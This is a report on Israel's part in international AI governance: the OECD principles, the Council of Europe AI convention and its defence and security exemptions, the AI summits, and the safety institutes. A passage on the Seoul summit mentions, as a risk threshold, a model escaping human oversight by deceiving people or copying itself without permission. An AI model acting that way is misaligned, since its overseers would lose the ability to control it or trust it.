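# Israel in international AI governance: the Council of Europe convention, the AI summits and the Gaza war

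## Who makes Israel's AI diplomacy, and its adherence to the OECD principles

International AI governance consists of the standards, declarations and treaties through which governments try to agree on how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Israel takes part in much of it. It is one of the 38 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. The OECD's council adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI in 2019. Israel also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024 as a non-member, and has joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI.

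These rules matter to Israel's economy. High-tech contributes 18% of gross domestic product, nearly twice the US share, according to *Proactive caution*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. About a quarter of Israeli high-tech companies are AI companies, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Gaza war, which began with the Hamas-led attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, has led to international dispute over the Israeli armed forces' use of AI.

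### The ladder of commitment

A government can commit itself to common rules in four degrees. The weakest is attending talks, where its delegates may alter a draft but the state takes on no obligation. The second is endorsing a non-binding declaration, which carries political weight. The third is signing a treaty, which declares an intention to join. The fourth is ratifying the treaty, a later and separate act, and only then does the state agree to be bound. Israel has signed the Council of Europe convention but not ratified it. *Israel signed Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, records that Israel signed on 5 September 2024 and that ratification depends on its domestic procedures.

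The ladder ranks commitments by legal weight, but a less binding commitment can have more practical effect. A ministry may, for example, put more work into a voluntary supply-chain group than into a treaty it has not ratified. Different levels also require different evidence. A list of participants shows only that Israel attended. Showing that it endorsed a text requires a list of adherents or an official statement, and an ally's signature is not evidence that Israel signed.

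### Who speaks for Israel

The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs do most of the work in international forums. The Ministry of Justice supplies legal expertise, and its Economic Law Department worked with the innovation ministry on the country's first AI policy, *Israel's Policy on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The innovation ministry convenes an inter-ministerial team every quarter to keep the various bodies' positions consistent. According to the Israel Innovation Authority, the team includes the foreign and justice ministries, the Ministry of Economy, the National Cyber Directorate, the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council. The Authority does not name the defence ministry, though its list is open-ended.

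In 2023 the ministry had proposed a more permanent body, an AI Policy Coordination Center staffed by civil servants, to lead Israel's representation in forums on AI regulation and standards. Chapter 9 of the 2025 Program, on Israel's position abroad, gives the coordinating role to the quarterly team and does not mention the Center. The State Comptroller of Israel, the country's public auditor, did commend the ministry in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for establishing a "knowledge center" on AI regulation and ethics. It is unclear whether that center has ever led a delegation.

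The National AI Directorate, a newer body that some outlets call the National AI Staff, is part of the Prime Minister's Office. Its head is Brigadier General (reserve) Erez Askal, also spelled Eskel. JNS's *Israel joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to shape global AI economy* lists the directorate's head among Israel's representatives at the Pax Silica conference, with the prime minister's economic adviser, Avi Simhon, and the finance ministry's chief economist, Shmuel Abramson. The innovation ministry has kept up its own diplomacy. In September 2026 it presented Israel's aims in AI and other sciences to about 120 ambassadors and science attachés, as reported by קונפורטס (2026), in *משרד המדע הציג לשגרירים ונספחים מדעיים את מפת החדשנות של ישראל*. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the prime minister's appointees handle alliances over chips and computing while the ministries handle rule-making.

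The political heads of these bodies may be about to change. The election of 27 October 2026 left Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc with 53 of the 120 seats in the Knesset, Israel's parliament. On 6 December Gadi Eisenkot, a former army chief who leads the Yashar party, told the president that he had formed a government, according to Al-Monitor's *Eisenkot announces new government in Israel, dealing blow to Netanyahu* (2026). Netanyahu stays in office until that government wins a confidence vote, according to EconoTimes' *Eisenkot’s Proposed Government Faces Knesset Confidence Vote* (2026).

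Gila Gamliel was still innovation minister on 10 November, when *Гила Гамлиэль за единство* (Йак, 2026) reported her views on a unity government. Gideon Sa'ar was still foreign minister on 13 November, when he won cabinet approval for a minerals initiative (The Jerusalem Post, *Israel moves to secure critical minerals for economy, defense industries*). Under Eisenkot, Yair Lapid would become foreign minister, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot seals 'Change Bloc' coalition pacts as emerging cabinet lineup takes shape* (2026). Oded Forer would become justice minister, according to the list in IsraelInfo's *Айзенкот объявил о завершении переговоров. Опубликован состав нового правительства* (2026), which has no innovation minister. Askal still headed the directorate on 9 November, when he opened a conference at Tel Aviv University, but his post is in the office that Eisenkot would take over.

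### Declared aims

The 2023 policy is meant for regulators of private firms. The innovation ministry recommended that each regulator decide whether AI in its field needs new rules, and match any rules to the risk of the particular use. It preferred this to one broad AI law, and favoured "soft" instruments such as voluntary standards, ethical principles and self-regulation. It also wanted Israeli rules to agree "to the extent possible" with those of leading countries and international organisations, so that companies face fewer barriers across borders.

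A minister adopted the policy, but the cabinet did not. Ofir Akunis, the innovation minister at the time, endorsed it on 13 December 2023, and IAPP treats it as Israel's official AI policy from that date. The State Comptroller of Israel, whose audit ran to March 2024, found that the government had not approved the policy's principles.

In Chapter 9 of the National Program, dated April 2025, under the heading of influencing international regulation, the Israel Innovation Authority describes Israel as an active and influential participant in the OECD, the Council of Europe's AI committee, the United Nations and the AI safety institutes. This is a government agency's assessment of its own country, and it does not show what Israel signed in any of these bodies. The Authority says Israel takes part to contribute its views to global rules, keep its own rules compatible with them, and "maintain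 Israel's freedom of action".

Chapter 9 does not define freedom of action. The term could refer to technological independence, which the chapter also pursues through research and computing, or to room for manoeuvre under international rules. The Program's list of objectives supports the second reading, because it gives freedom of action as a reason for joining the forums that write standards. Compatibility and freedom of action then fit together well enough, since a state that helps to draft a rule can steer it towards what it already does, and can later depart from the text if the rule is non-binding.

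The Program does not cover defence, which it leaves to "the responsible entities", but it still has links to defence. The defence ministry's research directorate belongs to Telem, the forum of public bodies behind the Program, and one of the Program's aims is to develop dual-use (civilian and military) technology with foreign partners. Neither the 2023 policy nor the Program gives an Israeli position on rules for military AI, although the State Comptroller of Israel recorded wide use of AI in the Gaza war, including operational use.

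On 16 June 2026 the government approved a further national program, which Askal's directorate had prepared. The provisions listed in Israel National News' *Govt. approves National Artificial Intelligence Program* (2026) mostly concern capacity: 100,000 processing units, a national quantum computer, workforce training and a national AI institute. The one provision on foreign relations calls for wider alliances and partnerships to strengthen Israel as a hub for developing and selling AI. Nothing in the article corresponds to chapter 9's aim of shaping global rules. The article is only a summary, so this does not prove that the government dropped the aim, but the emphasis has moved towards sovereignty and alliances. Askal's speech in November, reported in i24NEWS's *Israel’s AI chief* (2026), had the same emphasis, with targets for energy, chips and a "sovereign" AI model. But he also said that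 Israel needs AI that people can trust, with clear responsibility for its results, which is close to the OECD's language.

### The OECD AI Principles

Israel's oldest commitment on AI is to the AI Principles, which are contained in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's council adopted the recommendation at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. The OECD (2019) announced that day that all 36 of its members at the time and six other countries had signed up, and Digital Policy Alert names Israel among the adherents. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best" to carry it out. It is not legally binding, so the Knesset does not need to ratify it.

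The first half of the Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds or operates AI, and adhering governments undertake to promote and implement them. The second half contains five recommendations to governments on research investment, digital infrastructure, regulation, skills and international cooperation. Israel's innovation ministry based its own six ethical principles on the first half, "with some adjustments".

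| OECD principle | Counterpart in Israel's 2023 policy |
|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Two principles: human-centric AI; equality and non-discrimination |
| Transparency and explainability | The same, "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases" |
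| Robustness, security and safety | Reliability, robustness, security and safety |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The ministry made some small changes to the OECD principles. It added national leadership to the first principle and wrote "public interests" where the OECD refers to democratic values. The OECD principles are non-binding, and the ministry stated that its own do not bind regulators or organisations either and should not be used for legal interpretation.

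The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI, and revised its AI principles on 3 May 2024. The revision added language on misinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and on people's ability to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. Israel's policy predates the revision by about five months. The ministry discussed disinformation as a reason for telling people when they are dealing with AI, but its six principles do not specifically address overriding or shutting down a dangerous system.

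The OECD's transparency principle shows what adherence involves in practice. If an Israeli bank uses AI to score loan applications, under the principle it should help people understand the system in general terms and make applicants aware that they are dealing with it. Where feasible and useful, it should explain in plain language the data and factors behind a score. It should also give rejected applicants enough information to challenge the result. The Israeli version covers notice and explanation, but allows both to be weighed against intellectual property and technical limits. It does not call for giving people the information they need to challenge a result.

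The government's part is to promote and implement the principle. Under Israel's sectoral approach, the banking regulator would decide whether to turn it into a rule. If the regulator does nothing, the OECD cannot impose a penalty, and the Recommendation offers the applicant no complaints procedure. Any remedy would have to come from existing Israeli law, such as privacy or consumer protection law. The OECD can only review implementation, through reports from its digital policy committee to the council. The first report came five years after adoption (OECD, 2024), and the next is due within five years of the revision. The 2024 review concluded that adherents as a group were implementing the Recommendation, which does not show whether each government was doing so.

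Israel has made an even lighter commitment through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large economies began in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Governments outside the G7 can support the process through a Friends Group. Israel joined the group on 9 June 2024, eight months into the Gaza war, according to the Hiroshima AI Process' *News & Updates*, a Japanese government page. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) describes the group as a voluntary framework for countries that support the "spirit" of the process, and puts its membership at 66 countries and regions. Companies that volunteer do the reporting under the code, so membership requires very little of a government. Israel also belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative linked to the OECD, which it joined some time after the 2020 launch.

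The recommendations to governments can be tested more rigorously than the principles because spending can be measured. The first asks governments to consider long-term public investment in AI research. In November 2024 the State Comptroller of Israel reported that Israel had committed only about 40% of the first phase of its AI budget by the end of 2023 (220 million of 550 million new shekels). The share was 11% for high-performance computing and 55% for skills, the subject of another recommendation. None of this breaches the OECD text, which asks governments only to "consider" the investment, but it is a weak record for a state that wants to shape other countries' rules. A Knesset research summary records a similar criticism, that the national program's limited scope hinders Israel's ability to become an influential player in AI.

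The Comptroller also found that no single body had overall responsibility for a national AI program. The directorate in the Prime Minister's Office now has that responsibility, at least formally. The Comptroller attributed the problem partly to a change of government. An innovation minister launched a national program in July 2022, a new government took office around the turn of the year, and the ministry stopped leading on AI at the national level. If the Knesset approves Eisenkot's cabinet, the program of June 2026 will also have to survive a change of government within months of its adoption.

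## The Council of Europe convention: negotiation, signature and no ratification

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the OECD principles, it could legally bind Israel if Israel and enough other signatories ratified it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Israel is not a member, but it helped to negotiate the treaty and signed it on the day it opened for signature.

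### Israel in the drafting committee

Israel joined the talks more than three years before the Gaza war. On 1 July 2020 the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's executive body, made Israel an observer in the committee studying whether an AI treaty was feasible (Council of Europe, *Israel obtains the observer status within the Ad hoc Committee*, 2020). Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the text, and Israel was one of 11 non-member states that took part. The negotiators finished in March 2024, five months into the war. The Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page still lists Israel as an observer.

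Taking part in the negotiations gave Israel a legal advantage. Under Article 30 of the treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) adopted on 17 May 2024, non-members that helped to draft it may sign without an invitation. Under Article 31, any other non-member must wait until the treaty is in force and then needs an invitation, which a single party can block. Israel's government, facing international court cases over Gaza, might have struggled to get one.

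The Israeli officials who took part in drafting the convention came from the innovation, justice and foreign ministries, the Innovation Authority and the National Digital Agency, according to *Israel Signs International Treaty on AI and Human Rights* (Ravia and Hammer, 2024), a note from the law firm Pearl Cohen. The note does not mention the defence ministry. The innovation ministry signed the convention for Israel, according to Digital Policy Alert.

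The fullest public account of Israel's position is a speech by Gilad Noam, the Deputy Attorney General for international law, published in IJL's *JUSTICE* (2025), the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers. The main dispute he describes was over private companies. Israel, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan argued that the draft provisions did not suit the private sector and could stifle innovation. According to *The Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Federmann Cyber Security Center at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, others replied that companies are central to AI, so a treaty that placed no duties on them would defeat its own purpose.

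The negotiators settled the question at the very end, largely in favour of Israel's group. According to Noam, the final text lets states apply its provisions to the private sector but does not require them to. That is true of the detailed obligations, but states also have a looser duty to deal with the risks that companies create. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, PACE, welcomed the draft but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

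Noam presents the outcome as proof that taking part in such forums brings influence. But he was describing his own office's work, and Israel was one of five states, including the United States, that made the same argument. His account shows what Israel wanted, but not how much Israel affected the result.

Israel's position on the treaty's security exemptions does not appear to be on the public record. In March 2024 dozens of civil society groups complained in an open letter that "some states" were pushing for a blanket exemption for national security and defence. TRT World's *Licence to abuse?* (2024) quotes the letter but does not identify those states. The defence exemption may have needed little lobbying, because the drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's Statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's remit.

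### What the treaty requires

Article 3(1)(a) requires each party to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities, or by private actors acting on their behalf, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty therefore still applies when a ministry hires a contractor to carry out such activities. The Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report specifically mentions contracts and public procurement. The report is the best guide to what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation.

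For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires governments to "address risks and impacts" either by applying the treaty's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, this duty is binding, but administrative and even voluntary measures can satisfy it. Each government must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the rule on companies as unclear and warns that this makes the law less predictable.

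Norway, the EU and Ukraine have made the declaration, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors. The EU will do so through its AI Act, a binding law on AI products and uses. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Israel need not make a declaration until it ratifies, and it has not announced a choice. Ukraine's option would fit both Israel's stance in the negotiations and the preference for voluntary standards in its 2023 policy.

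The rest of Article 3 contains three exemptions:

- **National security, Article 3(2).** A party need not apply the treaty to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests. The text adds an "understanding" that such activities will comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.
- **Research, Article 3(3).** The treaty does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
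- **National defence, Article 3(4).** Matters of national defence are outside the treaty altogether.

Opinio Juris calls the national security clause a blanket exemption, but the drafters did limit it. According to the explanatory report, it applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to national security, so a dual-use system stays under the treaty when officials use it for something else. Ordinary policing is also covered by the treaty unless national security is at stake. But each government makes the first judgement about its own security. An exempt activity must still comply with human rights law, as it would without the treaty, but the government need not follow the treaty's own rules on risk assessment, remedies and reporting.

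Noam sees that machinery as the treaty's main innovation, since the treaty creates no new human rights. Article 16 requires governments to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems throughout each system's life. These measures include documentation and monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use and consultation with people whose rights the system may affect. Governments must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, though the treaty itself bans none.

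Article 14, on remedies, requires the authorities to document the use of any system that could significantly affect human rights and, where appropriate, to inform the people affected. The information must be sufficient for them to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. Israel's 2023 policy has no such provision, so ratification would place greater demands on public bodies than the policy places on private firms.

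Under Article 14, governments decide which effects count as significant, and they owe remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations require them. The Federmann Cyber Security Center also found it surprising that the treaty gives people no explicit right to a human decision, as EU data protection law does in some cases. But the explanatory report gives human review as an example of the safeguards that Article 15 requires.

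The convention leaves enforcement mostly to its parties. Each must set up or designate an independent oversight mechanism at home, and report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty provides no fines and no international court where individuals can bring a case, and Israel is outside the European Court of Human Rights. Lawyers at Bird & Bird concluded that the lack of strict enforcement criteria could limit the treaty's effect, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*.

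The convention's one political penalty could affect Israel, which is not a member of the Council of Europe. Under Article 23(8), the Conference may restrict a non-member's participation if the Committee of Ministers has cut off relations with that state over serious violations of the Council's basic standards. A party can leave the convention at a few months' notice.

### Three systems under Article 3

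Suppose that the treaty were in force and Israel had ratified it. Its effect on three kinds of Israeli system would be very different.

The first is software that helps the army choose targets in Gaza. The army is a public authority, so Article 3(1)(a) would normally cover the software, but choosing military targets is a matter of national defence, which Article 3(4) excludes from the treaty. Israel would not have to make a declaration or give reasons to use this exemption, and it would apply even if a private company had built the software. The laws of war would still apply, but the treaty's requirements for risk assessments and remedies would not.

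If police in Tel Aviv used facial recognition to find a burglar, the treaty would cover it as ordinary law enforcement by a public authority. The Federmann Cyber Security Center likewise concludes that facial recognition would probably be within scope. The authorities would have to assess the risk of false matches, monitor the system and document its use. If the system significantly affected human rights, a suspect would need a way to complain and, where appropriate, enough information to contest the match. If the police used the same cameras to look for a suspected bomber, Israel could invoke the national security exemption for that search, but the burglary search would remain covered.

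It is harder to determine whether the treaty would apply at a checkpoint in the West Bank. According to Amnesty International, as reported by TRT World, Israeli forces have used a facial recognition system called Red Wolf at checkpoints in Hebron since at least 2022. It scans Palestinians' faces without their consent, compares them with a database that contains only Palestinians, and adds faces it does not recognise. It can also block a person's passage. The operator is again a public authority, so whether the treaty applied would depend on its exemptions and territorial scope.

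Israel could argue that a military checkpoint is a matter of national defence, or at least of national security. It already justifies its surveillance in the West Bank on security grounds. A critic could answer that most people at a checkpoint are going to work or school, and that checking their identity is closer to policing or border control, which the explanatory report treats as normally within the treaty's scope. The treaty defines neither "national defence" nor "national security". The Conference of the Parties could recommend an interpretation, but no court could impose one.

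The research exemption would be harder for Israel to use. Issa Amro, a Palestinian human rights defender in Hebron, told TRT World he suspected that the authorities were using residents to test their technology, but he gave no proof. If he were right, Article 3(3) would not exempt the tests as research, because scanning people's faces at a checkpoint can interfere with their rights.

Territory is a separate obstacle. Article 32 lets a state specify the territory to which the treaty will apply, and Ukraine has used it to exclude areas under Russian occupation until it regains control. Israel has made no territorial declaration. It has long held that the human rights treaties it has joined do not apply in the West Bank, a view that the International Court of Justice rejected in 2004, and the same disagreement would probably arise over this convention. Territory would be less of an obstacle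 in East Jerusalem, where the authorities use a camera network called Mabat 2000, because Israel applies its own law there, though it could still invoke the security exemption.

The treaty's application to the checkpoint is therefore disputed, and ratification alone would not resolve it.

### The signature and its critics

Israel signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. The other signatories that day were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, according to the Council of Europe.

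In *Israel signs global treaty to address risks of artificial intelligence* (The Times of Israel), Sharon Wrobel quoted two Israeli officials on the reasons for signing. Gila Gamliel, the innovation minister, said that signing showed Israel's commitment to "responsible innovation and human rights values" and made it "a full partner in the creation of international policy". Noam said that, despite the pain and challenges of the war, Israel had to stay involved in international processes. He said it also wanted to signal to its allies that it shared their aim of encouraging innovation while protecting human rights.

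Both officials were talking about Israel's standing abroad as well as about AI. Noam made this clearer a few months later in his speech in IJL's *JUSTICE*, where he placed the convention among projects that were "not related to the war" and aimed to strengthen Israel's position in the international community. Until that point in the speech, he had spoken mainly about cases in international courts, and he had helped to represent Israel at the International Court of Justice that year. The war did not stop Israel from negotiating or signing, and it seems to have given the government another reason to be seen in a human rights forum.

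Critics objected to Israel joining the convention. The Mondoweiss opinion piece *Israel is joining the first global AI convention, here’s why that’s dangerous* accused Israel of "glaring hypocrisy" for helping to write rules on ethical AI while using AI to select targets in Gaza and to watch Palestinians in the West Bank. Mona Shtaya of the advocacy group Digital Action told TRT World, a Turkish state broadcaster, that it was "profoundly ironic" to see Israel celebrate. Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, told the same outlet that he expected Israel to invoke national security and apply none of the treaty's principles to the occupation.

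Common Dreams reported that Jewish Voice for Peace, an American group critical of Israel, had accused Israel of violating the convention. The accusation followed reports that Israeli soldiers were using Arbel, a computerised aiming system for rifles and machine guns. It is legally wrong because the treaty was not in force, Israel had not ratified it, and a soldier's weapon in wartime falls under the defence exemption. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, had already pointed out that the treaty would not affect how Israel uses AI to select and attack targets in Gaza, as Computer Weekly reported.

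The exemption defeats the legal claim but not the charge of hypocrisy, because a government's forces can act against the values it endorses without breaking a treaty. Krieg's objection depends on the exemptions, since he thinks they let Israel sign without giving up much. His prediction is most plausible for the army. The treaty would impose real duties on police and other civilian authorities inside Israel, and the critics say little about those duties.

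Krieg also warned that governments could avoid the treaty by handing AI work to private contractors. The treaty is stronger on this than he suggests, because contractors acting for a public authority have the same obligations as the authority. But only the looser duty in Article 3(1)(b), which Israel worked to keep flexible, would apply to a company that develops surveillance tools on its own account and sells them abroad.

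### Where ratification stands

The treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) dates that ratification to 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from members. If all four arrived in December 2026, the treaty would take effect in April 2027 at the earliest, because Article 30 requires a wait of at least three months.

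None of the 20 states on the list had ratified. Israel is therefore not unusually slow, and the four states that sided with it on private companies had not ratified either. There appears to be no public record of an Israeli bill, cabinet decision or official timetable for ratification, or of a decision against it.

Some published accounts differ. Wrobel and TRT World both reported that 57 countries had signed, a figure that probably comes from the number of states that negotiated the text (46 members and 11 non-members). An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) said that enough countries, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway, had ratified the treaty for it to take effect on 1 November 2025. The Dutch database shows no ratification by the United Kingdom or Norway, and does not list France even as a signatory.

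For now, Israel has only the limited duty of a signatory. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Israel is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but many lawyers regard this rule as customary law, which would bind Israel anyway. The rule does not oblige Israel to carry out risk assessments, provide remedies or submit reports. Military uses of AI could not easily breach it either, because the Council of Europe convention excludes national defence.

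A signatory can end even this duty by announcing that it does not intend to join. Israel did so in 2002 with the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. It has made no such announcement about the AI convention.

Israel might not need to pass an AI law to ratify the convention. Governments can rely on existing legislation or administrative measures, so Israel could build on its privacy and equality laws. It would still have to file its declaration on private companies, designate an independent oversight mechanism and help fund the Conference of the Parties. It could not exempt itself from particular articles, because Article 34 allows only one reservation, for federal states.

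Israel's experience with another treaty suggests how long ratification can take. In 2019 it was among the first countries to sign the Singapore Convention on Mediation, which makes mediated commercial settlements enforceable across borders. According to Noam in IJL, his office led the effort to amend the Courts Law so that Israel could ratify, and the Knesset passed the amendment only in July 2024. No comparable preparation for the AI convention is visible. The innovation ministry signed it, and Eisenkot's proposed cabinet has no innovation minister to take it further.

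## The AI summits and the US-led Pax Silica group

The AI summits require far less of governments than the Council of Europe convention does. Since November 2023, governments, AI companies and researchers have met at four summits, and each has produced a non-binding declaration. Israel endorsed texts at three of them but is not listed among the endorsers of the Paris declaration.

| Summit | What governments agreed to pursue | Head of Israel's delegation | Did Israel endorse? |
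|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Joint study of risks from the most capable AI models, and national policies to match | No name in the official text | Yes |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk, safety testing, wider access to AI | No name in the official text | Yes, the Ministerial Statement only |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Access to AI, its effects on jobs and the environment, coordination of rules | Unclear whether Israel sent a delegation | No |
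| New Delhi, 18–19 February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills, science and trusted AI | Ilan Fluss, Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Yes |

A footnote in the Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) limits the statement to civilian AI and describes this as the approach of the previous summits. Israel's endorsements at Bletchley and Seoul therefore did not commit its armed forces to anything.

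### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Bletchley summit opened less than four weeks into the Gaza war. Netanyahu had been due to attend, but by 21 October the war had made this unlikely (BNN Bloomberg, 2023). Some British Foreign Office officials then suggested excluding Israel because they feared that Netanyahu would raise the war and overshadow the host, Rishi Sunak, according to The JC's *Foreign Office officials 'suggested excluding Israel from AI summit'*, which cites The Times. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, and the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, were angry at the advice, and Cleverly redrafted it before it went to Downing Street.

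The officials were reportedly worried about publicity, not about how Israel used AI or conducted the war. On the first day of the summit, Netanyahu was still expected to speak remotely, according to The New Arab's *UK civil servants want Israel banned from key AI summit at Bletchley* (2023). It is unclear whether he did. The war may have lowered the rank of Israel's representative, but Israel kept its place at the summit.

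*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including Israel, and the EU. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They agreed to identify shared risks and to build their own policies in response. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, and that countries should consider the value of "pro-innovation" and proportionate regulation. Israel's innovation minister endorsed a similar policy six weeks later, so the declaration did not require Israel to change its approach.

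Separately from the summits, Israel joined 17 other countries later that November in a 20-page agreement on AI security. It called on companies to make AI systems "secure by design" and to protect customers and the public from misuse. Calcalist's *Global effort to keep AI safe from rogue actors gains momentum* describes it as non-binding and mostly general.

At the AI Seoul Summit, Israel endorsed the ministers' statement but not the leaders' declaration. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science. On 22 May, ministers from 27 countries, including Israel, and a representative of the EU issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Some accounts, including *France's AI Action Summit* from the Washington think tank CSIS, give Seoul only 11 signatories, which matches the leaders' declaration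 but leaves out the ministers' statement.

The ministers were more specific than the governments at Bletchley had been. They recognised a duty to set up frameworks for managing the risks of frontier models available in their countries, and to promote outside evaluation of models developed there. They also planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Examples were a model that could meaningfully help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

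Most of this work falls to governments whose companies build frontier models, above all the United States, so endorsing it placed little burden on Israel. The ministers also affirmed the importance of acting consistently with the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons, "in accordance with each state's obligations". This passage could have been more awkward for Israel, which signed the chemical weapons treaty in 1993 but never ratified it, and has not joined the biological weapons treaty. The qualification allowed Israel to endorse the passage without accepting either treaty.

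### Paris and New Delhi

France moved the summit's focus from safety to investment and the use of AI, and invited many more people. CSIS counted over 1,000 participants from more than 100 countries, compared with about 100 people at Bletchley. The final statement set priorities such as narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. Its modest practical measures included a platform for public-interest AI, backed by nine founding countries, and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs.

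Israel is not on the list issued on 11 February 2025, and CSIS does not mention it among the countries that declined. The list includes 57 states, counting Estonia once although it appears twice, along with international organisations, research bodies and the AI company Hugging Face. CSIS counts 61 countries and regional blocs. Published totals vary because people count different things and because of later additions.

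The United States and the United Kingdom gave at least partial explanations. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Israel does not appear to have given a public reason.

Idit Zamir-Yaffe, who heads AI work at the RISE Israel Institute, offered two possible explanations the following week in *Israel's AI dilemma*. She argued that staying out fitted Israel's preference for flexible regulation, but she suspected that Israel was simply following the United States, without a strategy of its own. As evidence that Israel lacked a strategy, she pointed to its fall from fifth to ninth place in the Tortoise Global AI Index, which she attributed mainly to low scores for government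 strategy. She cited no official statement about Paris.

The lists of signatories only weakly support her suspicion. Six of the 29 participants at Bletchley are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the United States, the United Kingdom, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Türkiye. But Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, all close partners of the United States, signed, so a government could endorse the statement and stay on good terms with Washington. It is also uncertain whether Israel deliberately refused to sign.

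A year later Israel was again among the endorsers. The AI Impact Summit (2026) lists it with 86 other countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency, for a total of 89. Press totals range from 88 to 91 because Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined late, as The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. The summit's list includes Bangladesh but not the other two, which suggests that Israel was among the original 88.

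The New Delhi Declaration is softer than the earlier texts. In most of it, governments only "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI applications and a shared library of tools for testing whether systems are trustworthy. It does not mention human rights or humanitarian law, both of which the Paris statement had included in its call for a global reflection. It refers twice to respect for national sovereignty or national laws, and on security it favours "industry-led voluntary measures".

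The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed this text, as did China, Russia and Iran. Israel and Iran had fought a war in June 2025, so an agreement that both could accept was unlikely to require much of either. Israel's endorsement is good evidence that it wanted to remain in the summit series. It gives little indication of which safety rules Israel would accept, and it does not explain Israel's absence from Paris, since the two texts differ in too many ways.

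### The safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The Israel Innovation Authority says in the National Program that Israel is influential in forums including the network of these institutes.

The network's early documents do not support that description. The network grew out of the annex to the Seoul Declaration, the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which Israel did not join. When the network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not joined the annex either, so a government could enter the network without doing so, but Israel was not a member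 at the time of that meeting, five months before the Program appeared.

The Authority may have meant looser cooperation. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement, Israel and the other governments planned to share good practice and evaluation data through their safety institutes "or other relevant institutions". A country could do that without belonging to the network. It is also unclear whether Israel has joined since. But the Program gives no example of what Israel did with the institutes, and the claim of influence remains unsupported.

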